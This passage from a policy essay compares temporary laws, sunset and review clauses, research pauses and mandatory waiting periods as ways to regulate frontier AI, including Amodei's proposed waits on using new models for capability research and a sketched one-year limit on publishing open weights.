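| Italy blocks ChatGPT, 2023 | Data leak | 11 days | Yes | Service returned after four weeks |
| EU agrees rules for general-purpose models, 2023 | ChatGPT's release | About a year | Partly | Duties took effect in August 2025 |
| House votes to bar state AI laws, 2025 | Fear of regulation and of China | Unclear | Only by a new law | Senate removed the clause |
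| EU postpones high-risk duties, 2026 | Late standards and industry pressure | About eight months | Yes | Duties due in 2027 and 2028 |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Apparently hacking risks | About two months | Yes | Voluntary reviews |
| US suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Reported flaw in safeguards | Days | Yes | Withdrawn after 18 days |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Incidents and calls for regulation | Weeks | Yes | No penalties |
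| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Summer break-ins | About six weeks to the announcement | Ban only by a new law | In committee |

Governments have clearly made some AI decisions in haste, including the two school and privacy bans of 2023 and the Fable suspension, so the third premise is partly true of them. But the bodies that imposed these restrictions could lift them just as easily. Legislatures' procedures make them slow both to pass laws and to repeal them, so quick decisions have tended not to be permanent. The danger is greater when a legislature acts as fast as an agency, as Congress did in the three days after the attacks of September 2001, though no legislature has yet done so with AI.

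Inaction has been the more common failure, at least in Washington. By early December 2026, four years after ChatGPT's release, Congress had passed no safety law for frontier models. Waiting isn't always a failure, since an early law might have aimed at the wrong risks, but Congress never said what evidence it was waiting for or when it would look again. Even after the incidents of 2026, it did not pass measures that had support in both parties, such as a duty to report incidents. No federal law required Google to tell the public about its May break-ins sooner than it did. A reporting duty would cost little and be easy to repeal.

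A legislature can delay a decision on AI without stalling it, as California did. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict AI safety bill in September 2024 and asked a group of experts to study the problem. They published their report in June 2025, and that September he signed a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Critics of the veto can still argue that the law is too weak.

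Inaction also makes later panic more dangerous. If a much worse incident happened in 2027, Congress would probably turn to an existing bill, as it did with Kefauver's drug bill in 1962. In December 2026 the bills included one that would let an official suspend a single dangerous model and one that would stop all advanced development with no end date. Legislators would be more likely to choose well between them if they had held hearings on both and fixed their faults before the panic.

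## Temporary rules and how they end

A legislature that has to act before it knows much can pass a rule that expires automatically. In the earlier worked example, a one-year restriction was far better than a permanent one, but only if it was likely to end once the danger turned out to be mild. Some temporary laws do expire on schedule, but others are renewed repeatedly until they are effectively permanent.

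### Ways to make a rule end

Most laws stay in force until somebody repeals them. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. In the United States, renewing a law takes the same steps as passing a new one. Both houses must approve it, and the president must sign it or Congress must override the veto. Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens by default, but that this difference is very important.

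A review clause obliges someone to study a law by a set date. Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022), in *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny*, distinguish it from a monitoring clause, which requires officials to keep collecting data, and an evaluation clause, which requires comparing the law's results with its aims. None of these clauses ends a law, so the law continues if legislators ignore the report. They are useful because they give legislators evidence when a sunset clause forces them to vote.

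A moratorium with an exit condition stops an activity until something happens, such as agreement on a safety test. It can end early if people solve the problem quickly. But it can also last indefinitely if nobody has to decide whether the condition is met, which is the flaw in the pause in the Sanders superintelligence bill.

Ackerman (2004), a constitutional scholar at Yale, designed a stricter rule for emergency powers after a terrorist attack. He thought a stable democracy would survive such an attack, but that politicians eager to calm the public might do permanent damage to its liberties. His remedy makes each renewal harder than the last:

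1. The executive may use emergency powers alone for one week, or two at most if the legislature is not in session.
2. A simple majority of the legislature can then extend them for two or three months.
3. The next two months require 60 percent.
4. The two months after that require 70 percent.
5. Every further two months require 80 percent.

If a vote fails, or nobody holds one, the powers lapse. Keeping them for a year would take about six votes, three of them requiring 80 percent support. Opposition parties would hold the majority of seats on the oversight committees, which would get immediate access to all documents, so legislators would not have to rely on the government's account when they voted.

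| Device | What keeps the rule going | If the legislature does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | A vote to renew | The rule lapses |
| Review clause alone | Nothing further | The rule continues |
| Moratorium with an exit condition | The condition remains unmet | The rule usually continues |
| Escalating majority | A larger vote each time | The rule lapses |

Ackerman's rule makes it easier for nervous legislators to change their minds. They can vote for the emergency while fear is greatest, then point to that record when they vote to end it. A president who knows he will soon need his opponents' votes also has a reason to use the powers sparingly. Ackerman contrasts this with Israel, which has been under an official state of emergency since its founding and whose parliament can renew it every year by simple majority.

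He accepts that elaborate emergency procedures might tempt officials to declare more emergencies. A bigger problem for AI is that his rule assumes the need for emergency powers fades. AI models keep improving, so a restriction might be more necessary after a year than at the start, and just over a fifth of legislators could then end it. The rule would soon matter in the new House of Representatives, where the Democrats, with 259 seats, could pass the first extension alone but would be two votes short of the 60 percent needed for the second. An ordinary American statute also couldn't bind a later Congress to the rule, because that Congress could pass a new law by simple majority.

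### The Patriot Act's long sunset

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in fear, six weeks after the attacks of September 2001. The act expanded surveillance powers, but it included sunset clauses that set 16 sections to expire at the end of 2005.

| When | What Congress did | Next expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2005 and February 2006 | Passed two short extensions | 10 March 2006 |
| March 2006 | Made 14 sections permanent and renewed the other two | 31 December 2009 |
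| December 2009 to February 2011 | Passed three short extensions | 27 May 2011 |
| May 2011 | Renewed the two sections for four years | 1 June 2015 |
| June 2015 | Let them lapse briefly, then renewed them with new limits | 15 December 2019 |
| November 2019 | Extended them in a spending bill | 15 March 2020 |
| March 2020 | Failed to agree on a renewal | None |

One of the two remaining sections let investigators follow a suspect who kept changing phones, and the other let them demand business records. In March 2020 the House passed a renewal, but the Senate approved only a short extension, and the House did not take it up. The Senate passed an amended renewal that May, but President Trump threatened a veto and the House dropped it. Investigators could still use the old powers in cases that had begun before the lapse.

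None of the 16 sections ended on time. Fourteen became permanent after little more than four years, and the other two lasted over 18 years instead of four. But the end date helped in 2015. Two years earlier, Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, had revealed that the government was using the business-records section to collect data on most Americans' phone calls. A federal oversight board then found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Because the section was about to expire, critics could block its renewal instead of winning a repeal, and Congress agreed to end the bulk collection.

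The sunset clause gave the critics leverage, but much of their evidence came from a leak. Congress had renewed the section several times while the public did not know how the government was using it. A slow and unreliable sunset was still better than none, since the authorisation of force that Congress passed in the same weeks of 2001 had no end date and is still in effect.

### How often temporary laws expire

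The Patriot Act may be unusual. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation, and Experimentalist Governance*, reports that temporary laws grew from 3.49 percent of all legislation in Israel's first Knesset (parliament) to 15.41 percent in the nineteenth. Contrary to what most scholars assumed, most of the temporary laws he studied did expire. This is the best available evidence on how often temporary laws end, though it covers only one country and includes ordinary laws as well as emergency ones. The Knesset has also kept renewing the state of emergency, so a high overall rate of expiry is weak evidence about the most contentious measures.

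Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 is a more encouraging case. It had a two-year limit, and most of its temporary powers ended in March 2022. The reviews before then were less impressive. In September 2020 the House of Commons spent only 90 minutes debating whether to keep the powers. Molloy and colleagues regard hurried debates and poor information as common failings. The foreword to their paper warns that a sunset clause may lead legislators to take too much on trust when they first pass a law. Molloy and colleagues recommend clearer drafting and a serious review before each renewal, for example by an independent reviewer who reports to the legislature.

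Gersen examined a second American law that followed the September 2001 attacks. Companies that insure other insurers had stopped covering terrorism, so in 2002 Congress agreed to share the losses from future attacks for three years. Gersen gives this law and the Patriot Act a "somewhat mixed review", although a temporary law seemed sensible when nobody could estimate the risk. Insurers may behave differently under a law they expect to end, which makes their behaviour a poor guide to permanent policy. The prospect of a second round of hearings also evidently did not make industry witnesses more candid. They had told Congress that terrorism was uniquely hard to insure, although insurers had lobbied for similar federal help with natural disasters.

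Gersen still favours temporary laws as the normal response to newly recognised risks. Kysar (2011) disagrees, arguing that sunset clauses tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. The Patriot Act partly supports both views. Its deadlines produced little information, but they let Congress act on information from other sources.

Congress has renewed the terrorism insurance programme four times, most recently until the end of 2027, but it let a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons expire in 2004. Insurers and property developers wanted the insurance programme to continue, and the gun lobby wanted the weapons ban to end, so the better-organised side won in both cases. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* offers another explanation. In its model, renewal depends on whether certain key legislators find the permanent law that would apply if the temporary one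 lapsed acceptable. The United States has no permanent federal rule for many AI activities, so a group of legislators content with no rule could get what they want by refusing to renew a temporary one.

A sponsor who adds an end date to an AI bill, hoping opponents will accept it because they will get another chance, may weaken the bill without gaining votes. Underhill and Ayres (2022) asked people how strongly they supported various laws, some of which had an end date. The end date did not raise support overall. It made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones.

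The strongest argument for temporary rules on new technology is that permanent ones may fit badly. Ranchordás (2015) recommends temporary rules with regular reviews when regulators can't predict how a technology will develop. Her example is the Segway, an electric scooter that fitted none of the existing vehicle categories, so the Dutch argued for almost six years before allowing it. Businesses often object that temporary rules leave them uncertain. Ranchordás answers in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* (2015) that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary to keep laws up to date with society, which makes the laws more dependable in the long run. The American record shows that sunset clauses often don't work as she argues they should.

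### Three pauses in biology

Scientists and their funders have also paused research that frightened them. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared the experiments might accidentally create a dangerous microbe.

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers paused work on making H5N1 bird flu easier to transmit, after two teams produced versions that could spread through the air between ferrets. In October 2014, the US government stopped funding new "gain-of-function" experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous.

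| Pause | Planned length | Actual length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Until a conference early the next year | About seven months | The conference agreed on safety precautions |
| H5N1 transmission, 2012–13 | 60 days | About a year | The researchers declared the pause's aims met |
| US gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | Until a new policy, with no date | Three years and two months | The government adopted a new review procedure |

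The pause on recombinant DNA experiments kept closest to its schedule because its organisers had planned from the start a meeting of the people who could end it. They met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most experiments could resume under precautions matched to the risk, and that a few should wait. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines the following year and later relaxed them as the feared accidents did not happen.

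The H5N1 pause had the most precise end date, but it lasted six times as long as planned because sixty days was too short for governments to settle their safety rules. Even when the researchers ended it, they excluded US-based and US-funded work because the US government had not yet decided on its conditions. The gain-of-function pause lasted longest. Ending it depended on an advisory board, the National Academies, the White House and the health department, none of which faced a binding deadline.

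All three pauses ended, which counts against the claim that a pause on research inevitably becomes permanent. In each case, research could resume because people had something to replace the pause with. The comparison with AI is less reassuring, because hardly any company had money at stake in recombinant DNA in 1974, and the field was small enough for most of its leaders to meet in one place. An AI developer that paused voluntarily would give up revenue and might not know whether its rivals had paused too.

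### Should a law made in a crisis expire?

Two scholars of American financial law disagree about this. Roberta Romano of Yale objects to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The vote was 423 to 3 in the House and 99 to 0 in the Senate. She argues that existing research gave little support to several of the act's main rules, such as limits on what else auditors may sell to the companies they audit. In her view, Congress knows least about a financial crisis when it is under the most pressure to legislate. She wants financial laws made in a crisis to expire after a few years unless Congress reconsiders and renews them.

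One part of the act supports her case. It required companies to pay for an outside audit of their internal financial controls, which was especially expensive for small ones. Regulators repeatedly postponed the requirement for the smallest companies, but Congress did not permanently exempt them until 2010.

John Coffee of Columbia thinks expiry would let the industry win. He argues that banks are few, rich and always interested in financial regulation, while the many investors and taxpayers are usually busy with other things. Only a crash makes the public angry enough to overcome the industry's resistance. Once the anger fades, regulators relax and the industry regains its influence. If the law expires then, its supporters have to get it passed again from a much weaker position, while the industry only has to block them.

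Later events gave Coffee some support. After the 2008 crash, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which imposed tougher supervision on banks with at least 50 billion dollars in assets. In 2018 it raised that threshold to 250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, with about 209 billion, failed in 2023, and the Federal Reserve, in its own review, put part of the blame on looser supervision. But the industry won the 2018 change even though Dodd-Frank had no end date, so permanence made the law harder to weaken but didn't prevent it.

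Romano's remedy works best when experience with a rule builds quickly and the people who benefit from it are organised enough to defend it. It could suit a rule on AI in hiring, because employers and applicants would see the effects every day. Coffee's objection is stronger when the danger is rare and the rule benefits the general public. A law that has prevented a catastrophe may look unnecessary after five quiet years.

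Rules on the most dangerous AI models have features of both. As Coffee would stress, their beneficiaries are scattered and the developers are rich, but the technology changes so fast that a five-year-old rule may cover the wrong models. One compromise is to let a restriction expire but make the duty to report incidents permanent. Legislators would then have evidence at the renewal vote even if the industry didn't want them to have it.

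### AI laws with an end date

Utah has already renewed a temporary AI law. Its 2024 act required some businesses to disclose their use of generative AI and was due to expire in May 2025. That spring, legislators extended it to July 2027 and passed a companion law that narrowed the disclosure duty. Sunset clauses should work this way, though legislators can't have learned much after a single year.

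Other measures use review clauses or fixed terms. California's 2025 law on frontier models requires a state department to advise every year, starting by January 2027, on whether the law's main definitions need updating. If legislators ignore the advice, the old definitions stay. In January 2026 a California senator, Steve Padilla, proposed a four-year ban on toys with AI chatbots to give regulators time to write safety rules. Josh Hawley's federal evaluation bill has a seven-year limit. Temporary measures can also loosen rules. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act of 2025 would let AI companies apply for renewable two-year waivers from federal regulations.

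### A one-year limit on publishing weights

The publication of open weights is a good candidate for a temporary restriction because nobody can undo it. In outline, an American law might answer the five questions like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What stops, and what continues? | Developers may not publish the weights of a new model that can break into well-defended networks without human help. Hosted access, internal use and models already public continue. |
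| What is to be learned? | How easily outsiders can strip the model's safeguards, how much it adds to what is freely available, and how fast defenders can fix the flaws it finds |
| Who decides at the end? | Congress, after a public report from a federal testing office and a separate one from a reviewer whom the opposition party chooses |
| By when? | Reports after nine months and a vote by the twelfth |
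| What happens if nobody decides? | The rule lapses. If a report is late, the rule continues for 90 days, once only. |

A lapse is more dangerous here than it was for the Patriot Act. When surveillance powers lapsed in June 2015, Congress restored them within days and little had changed. If this rule lapsed for one day, a developer could publish a model that nobody could ever recall. Developers might even save up models to release that day. The law should therefore require, for a year after a lapse, 30 days' notice before anyone publishes a model that the rule had covered. This would give Congress a last chance to act on a specific model before its release.

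The restriction could also last longer than it should. Congress might renew it in a few lines of a spending bill, as it did with the Patriot Act's powers in 2019. Requiring a separate recorded vote would make this harder, although a later Congress could waive the requirement. In the worked example where delay did lasting harm, a temporary rule was acceptable if the chance of it lasting too long was no more than about one in four. The Israeli evidence suggests that an ordinary temporary law might meet that standard, but the Patriot Act suggests that a law passed in fear might not.

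Foreign developers could undermine the rule without violating it. If a Chinese company published an equally capable model in the third month, American developers would lose customers and researchers would lose access to American models, with little gain in safety. The law should let the testing office report such a release immediately and require Congress to vote within 60 days on ending the rule early. American courts might also strike down the law, since some have treated computer code as protected speech.

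The year could also end without useful evidence, because a testing office that started hiring on the day the law passed might have little to report nine months later. Congress would then vote with a less attentive public and a better-prepared industry. It could avoid much of this by funding the office before passing any restriction and starting the one-year period only when the office is ready. A fixed latest date would keep a slow start from prolonging the rule.

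## Waiting periods and review deadlines

A fixed delay can slow a decision without a second vote in the legislature. A waiting period sets the minimum time before someone may act, and a review deadline sets the maximum time an official may take to decide. American merger law combines them. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and then usually wait 30 days. Officials can extend the wait by asking for more information, but if they do nothing, the companies may merge once the wait ends.

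A waiting period doesn't require anyone to judge whether the companies are panicking, which is an advantage because panic is so hard to recognise at the time. But it also delays people who are calm and have a good reason to hurry. Researchers have studied how gun buyers, share traders and drug reviewers behave under mandatory waits or deadlines, and the results differ a lot.

### A few days' wait for a handgun

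Some American states make handgun buyers wait, typically two to seven days, to receive their gun, in the hope that a murderous or suicidal impulse will pass. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) used every change in these laws from 1970 to 2014 to compare how gun deaths changed in states that adopted a wait with how they changed elsewhere. After adjusting for differences such as poverty, age and alcohol consumption, it found that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17 percent, or roughly 36 a year in an average state. Other homicides did not rise significantly, so would-be killers don't seem to have switched weapons.

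States that choose a waiting period may also be changing in other ways. The Brady Act, a federal law that took effect in 1994, allows a better test because it imposed new waiting periods on 19 states. It required background checks on handgun buyers and a five-day wait to carry them out. Luca and colleagues again found a drop of 17 percent. An earlier study by Jens Ludwig and Philip Cook had found no clear effect of the Brady Act on homicides, but Luca and colleagues classified 16 states differently, partly because some already had waiting periods.

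The estimated effect depends on statistical choices. Without a separate adjustment for background checks, the Brady estimate falls to about 10 percent and could be due to chance. When the model includes all the other adjustments and a separate long-run trend for each state, the estimated drop in gun homicides over the longer period is about 12 percent, and there is no clear effect on gun suicides.

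Other research is less favourable. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* estimates that waiting periods reduce gun homicides by only 1 percent, with a plausible range from a 13 percent fall to a 14 percent rise. That range excludes the 17 percent fall that Luca and colleagues found. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* reports that research suggests waiting periods may reduce gun suicides, but that evidence on homicides is limited. This is nearly the opposite of what Luca and colleagues concluded. Waiting periods probably save some lives, but it is unclear how many, or whether they prevent mainly homicides or suicides.

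This is still some of the best evidence from outside the laboratory that a short delay can weaken an impulse, and it fits the experiment in which a ten-minute delay made students more willing to accept low offers. But it applies poorly to AI companies. A developer that uses its new model to help build the next one is rarely acting on impulse, and has probably planned to do so for months.

The Brady Act's other reason for its five-day wait, to give the police time to check the buyer, applies better to AI decisions. When an instant checking system replaced the federal wait in November 1998, many states dropped their waiting periods too. A wait meant to allow a check should last about as long as the check takes, and someone should actually do the check.

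### Traders who sell before the halt

Stock exchanges use a similar rule, called a circuit breaker, which stops trading after a steep fall so that investors can calm down and gather information. China introduced one in January 2016. It would stop trading for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies fell 5 percent from the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if the index fell 7 percent.

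The index reached both limits on 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule. After the 15-minute halt, it fell to the second limit in seven minutes. On 7 January the entire session lasted 30 minutes, and the regulator suspended the rule that day.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) explains how a trading halt can cause the fall it is meant to contain. The model has two kinds of investor, one more optimistic than the other. The optimists borrow to buy more shares, which is manageable as long as they can sell when bad news arrives. A halt could leave them stuck with the shares and the debt, so they sell as the price nears the limit that triggers it. The price then has to fall far enough for the pessimists to buy what the optimists are selling. The market is therefore more likely to reach the limit, which economists call the magnet effect.

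In the model, circuit breakers still reduce the chance of an extremely large price swing in one day, but they make medium-sized swings more likely. If regulators set the limit that triggers a halt using data from before the rule existed, they will underestimate how often the market will reach it, and may set it too tight.

The published version of the study, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), adds evidence from American trades between 2013 and 2020 in a contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. As prices approached the limit, volatility and trading increased, as the model predicts. This supports the model but doesn't prove that the approaching halt caused the increase, because markets tend to be more volatile after a big fall anyway.

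China's experience is also hard to interpret. Investors had other reasons to sell that week, including weak manufacturing figures and a falling currency, and Chinese shares kept falling later in the month without the circuit breaker. A related rule limits how far a share's price can move in a day. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) reports no consensus on whether such limits pull prices toward them or calm them, and *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) argues that they calm them. Still, those seven minutes on 4 January are hard to explain unless some investors were rushing to sell before the market closed.

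Chen recommends looking for direct evidence that a market has stopped working, instead of relying on the price alone. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that the American circuit breaker stopped trading four times in ten days in March 2020, and that Chen saw no obvious signs of dysfunction as the market approached the limit. The market was reacting to a pandemic, which was a good reason for prices to fall.

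### Drug reviewers and the calendar

Review deadlines are meant to keep officials from taking too long. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency agreed to decide on most new drugs by a target date. By 2008 it was promising to decide on 90 percent of new drugs within ten months, or six for priority drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The fees also paid for many more reviewers, so the deadlines alone don't explain the drop.

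In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, found that drug approvals had begun to bunch up just before the FDA's review deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times, and 4.4 times the odds of later needing the FDA's strongest warning. Few drugs are ever withdrawn, so these figures are very imprecise, and the plausible range for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

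Drugs approved after the deadline were safer than those approved just before it. If the cause were that drugs with hidden problems take longer to review, the later approvals should have been at least as risky. FDA officials raised a stronger objection, saying that the data contained errors and that the link was no longer statistically significant after they corrected them. Carpenter and his co-authors defended their conclusion, and in 2012 he and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

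Even if Carpenter is right, the deadlines may have been worth having. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster approval had saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most about 56,000. A deadline can do more good than harm by keeping a regulator from stalling, even if it causes some careless decisions in the final weeks. A reviewer who needs another month for a specific test should be able to extend the deadline once, with a public explanation, instead of having to choose between approving the drug and missing the target.

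### Fourteen days, or sixty to ninety

In his November essay, Amodei proposed a waiting period for AI, separate from Anthropic's six-week training delay. For 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Research on safety, security and alignment is exempt. Anthropic calls this an experiment and may lengthen the wait.

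He also wants Congress to impose a longer wait of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" on every frontier developer. A qualified agency could extend it substantially, and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reports that he has in mind for this role the AI centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency.

Both waits target recursive self-improvement. AI companies have used models for years to help build better ones in minor ways, such as writing code that filters training data. Amodei is concerned about the extreme case, where a model builds its successor without any human involvement or understanding, and the successor then does the same. AI cannot do this yet, but he thinks it may be able to soon. A waiting period would give people time in each round to study the new model before it influences the next one. He compares it to a control rod, which slows the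 chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

The 14-day wait is narrower than most other proposals to slow AI. Anthropic could still sell the new model, fix its faults and train other models with the help of older ones. The wait also ends automatically, so nobody can extend it by failing to act, as they could with the pause in the Sanders bill. But the rule doesn't specify what anyone must learn before the wait ends or require anyone to decide whether the model is ready. Anthropic could still use the model on the fifteenth day if the tests were unfinished.

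### How much would a wait slow AI down?

During a wait, researchers can keep working with the previous model. How much time they lose therefore depends on how much more useful the new one is:

Extra time per generation = length of the wait × (1 − s)

The variable s is the speed of research with the older model as a share of its speed with the new one. If s is 0.5, a 14-day wait sets research back seven days.

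Suppose each generation would take 120 days without a wait, so six would take 720 days. The table shows how much time waiting would add to that total.

| Speed of research with the older model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the speed with the new one | 17 days | 72 days | 108 days |
| 50% | 42 days | 180 days | 270 days |
| No progress during the wait | 84 days | 360 days | 540 days |

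With the older model at half speed, Anthropic's rule would slow progress by about 6 percent, and the legal wait would slow it by 25 to 38 percent.

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, which gives some idea of what s might be today. METR thought that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for about 80 percent of the increase. If so, Anthropic would still work at about 60 percent of its present speed without that contribution. A wait takes away only the newest model, so s is probably higher. On these assumptions, the 14-day rule would delay Anthropic by at most about six days per generation, and a legal wait by 24 to 36. METR's estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.3 to three times as fast, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

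A waiting period therefore slows research little while AI contributes little to it, and more as that contribution grows. This is useful because the wait matters most if progress starts to accelerate. Suppose the first generation takes 120 days and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Six generations would take about 236 days, and the sixth would take less than four. People would have almost no time to examine one model before the next arrived. If research stopped during each wait, the sixth generation would instead take about 18 days under Anthropic's rule, or 64 to 94 under the legal one.

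But research might continue during the wait. An older model working at half the speed could build that sixth generation in about eight days, before a 14-day wait ended. The new model couldn't help with research until its own wait ended, so the wait would slow the cycle without guaranteeing people two weeks between models. It would be harder to build a new model before a 60-day wait ended.

### Too short, and nobody watching

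Häggström calculated the 84 days in the bottom row of the table, and he meant the figure as a criticism. He assumed that Anthropic will lose the ability to stop its models after six more generations, and that no progress happens during the waits. He thinks both assumptions favour Anthropic, yet the waits would still give humanity less than three extra months. By the same calculation, the legal wait would give about 12 to 18 months.

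The value of the extra time depends on what people do with it. If an 84-day delay only postpones a disaster, it gains just 84 days. If people use the time to find a flaw that would otherwise have passed into the next model, it could be worth far more. Fourteen days seems short for that. By one tester's account, some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities took two months to find, so a 60-day wait would at best be just long enough. Even a limited delay prevents a new model from starting on its successor immediately, a modest benefit that Amodei cites in its defence, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

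Tech Trenches raises the more practical problem that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt. Amodei's essay doesn't say that anyone will check the 14 days or publish a record of which jobs used the model. Even an honest company can find it hard to decide what counts as safety work. For example, teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better researcher.

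Anthropic's embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work within the company, could check both the timing and the exemption. However, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, says that developers have not given such evaluators all the access they were promised, partly to protect intellectual property. The company could address this fairly cheaply by logging every job that uses the new model. An evaluator could then inspect a sample of the exempt jobs without seeing the company's most valuable secrets.

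### Fear of the regulator and of foreign rivals

Other critics worry more about who would enforce a legal wait. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, called the plan "Skynet with a press office", after the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his argument that Amodei spends pages on controlling AI and none on controlling the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. Le Pogam also expects rules written for companies with large legal teams to keep new competitors out.

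His fear applies more to Amodei's wider plan, which would let the government block a model, than to the waiting period. A 60-day wait leaves an official little to decide, but with the power to extend it "substantially", an agency could turn a short delay into an indefinite ban without a vote in Congress. To prevent that, the law could allow only one extension of fixed length, require published reasons and let the developer appeal to a court. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill that Anthropic itself circulated in October, under which the Commerce Department would have had to ask a federal judge to halt a model.

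If the agency had to decide whether to extend a wait before it ran out, its reviews would probably bunch up near the deadline, as the FDA's do, especially if several companies finished models in the same month. A drug stays off the market when the FDA misses a deadline, but if this agency missed one, the model would start working on its successor. Fees from developers, like those drug companies pay, could fund enough staff to make missed deadlines less likely.

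In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published before Amodei's proposal, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm, partly because governments might do it badly. They want any policy to avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage. A voluntary wait does put cautious companies at a disadvantage, since only they lose time. A legally required wait solves this problem within the United States, because if two American rivals each wait 60 days, the leader keeps roughly the same lead.

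A legal wait in the United States does not solve the problem of foreign competition. Hot Air argues that slowing AI is impossible because China is close behind and will not adopt such a rule. If the older model works at half the speed of the newer one, the wait would cost American developers 30 to 45 days per generation. A six-month lead over Chinese developers would disappear after four to six generations if Chinese developers continued at full speed and didn't depend on American models. A 12-month lead would last about twice as long.

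Evidence about China's intentions is mixed. Freedom Bunker reports that researchers from ByteDance and several Chinese institutions published a five-stage plan in September for AI that improves itself. When Amodei called for a slowdown that month, a Foreign Ministry spokesman complained of "fearmongering". But China's AI safety framework warns of a trend towards recursive self-improvement, so its government at least recognises the danger. Mowshowitz thinks that America's lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that there are other ways to restrain China. A sensible compromise would be to let the agency shorten the wait if a foreign rival came close, though this would give American companies a reason to exaggerate the rival's progress.

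### Would developers rush to beat the rule?

Once in force, Amodei's wait would give developers no reason to rush, because the clock would start whenever they finished training a model. Handgun waiting periods work the same way, since the wait begins whenever the buyer purchases the gun. But developers could see the date the law took effect coming and try to act before it, much as traders can gain a lot by selling before a trading halt.

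Nobody has shown that AI developers are doing this. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, but that was before Amodei published his figures, and nothing links the releases to fear of a law. The evidence from forestry is better. American law can stop landowners from felling trees where endangered species live. Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael studied over a thousand forest plots in North Carolina and found that owners near colonies of a protected woodpecker were more likely to cut their trees, and cut them younger, destroying the habitat before the birds could move in and trigger the restrictions.

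AI developers would be less tempted to rush. A developer that finished a model just before the law took effect would avoid one wait of at most 60 to 90 days, and all its later models would still have to wait. Training is hard to speed up much, but a developer could shorten its safety tests, which would defeat the purpose of the law. It would have a much stronger reason to do so if it expected the agency to extend the wait to a year. A firm upper limit on the wait would therefore reduce both the rush and the regulator's power.

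Two other loopholes would remain after the law took effect. A company could use a partly trained model for research before declaring its training finished. It could also release a series of small upgrades, none of which counted as "significantly" more capable than the last. The law could close these loopholes by covering unfinished models and comparing each upgrade with the last model that had completed a waiting period.

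Developers could have long notice of the law. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably pass the Senate, but that overriding a presidential veto would be hard. Long notice need not cause a rush if the law restricts how developers use a model instead of when they train it. From the law's starting date, developers could not use a frontier model less than 90 days old to work on its successors, even if its training had ended before that date. A developer that finished training a week earlier would then gain only about a week of use. Congress could therefore give the agency a year to hire its testers without giving developers much reason to hurry.

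## Staged release and thresholds agreed in advance

A waiting period delays a harmless model for as long as a dangerous one. Staged release and capability thresholds make the delay depend on what people learn about the model. In a staged release, a developer first gives a model to a few users or holds back some of its functions, then widens access as evidence comes in. With a capability threshold, a developer or regulator decides ahead of time what it will do if a model turns out to have a particular dangerous ability.

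### From GPT-2 to Astra

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing prose, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full version in November.

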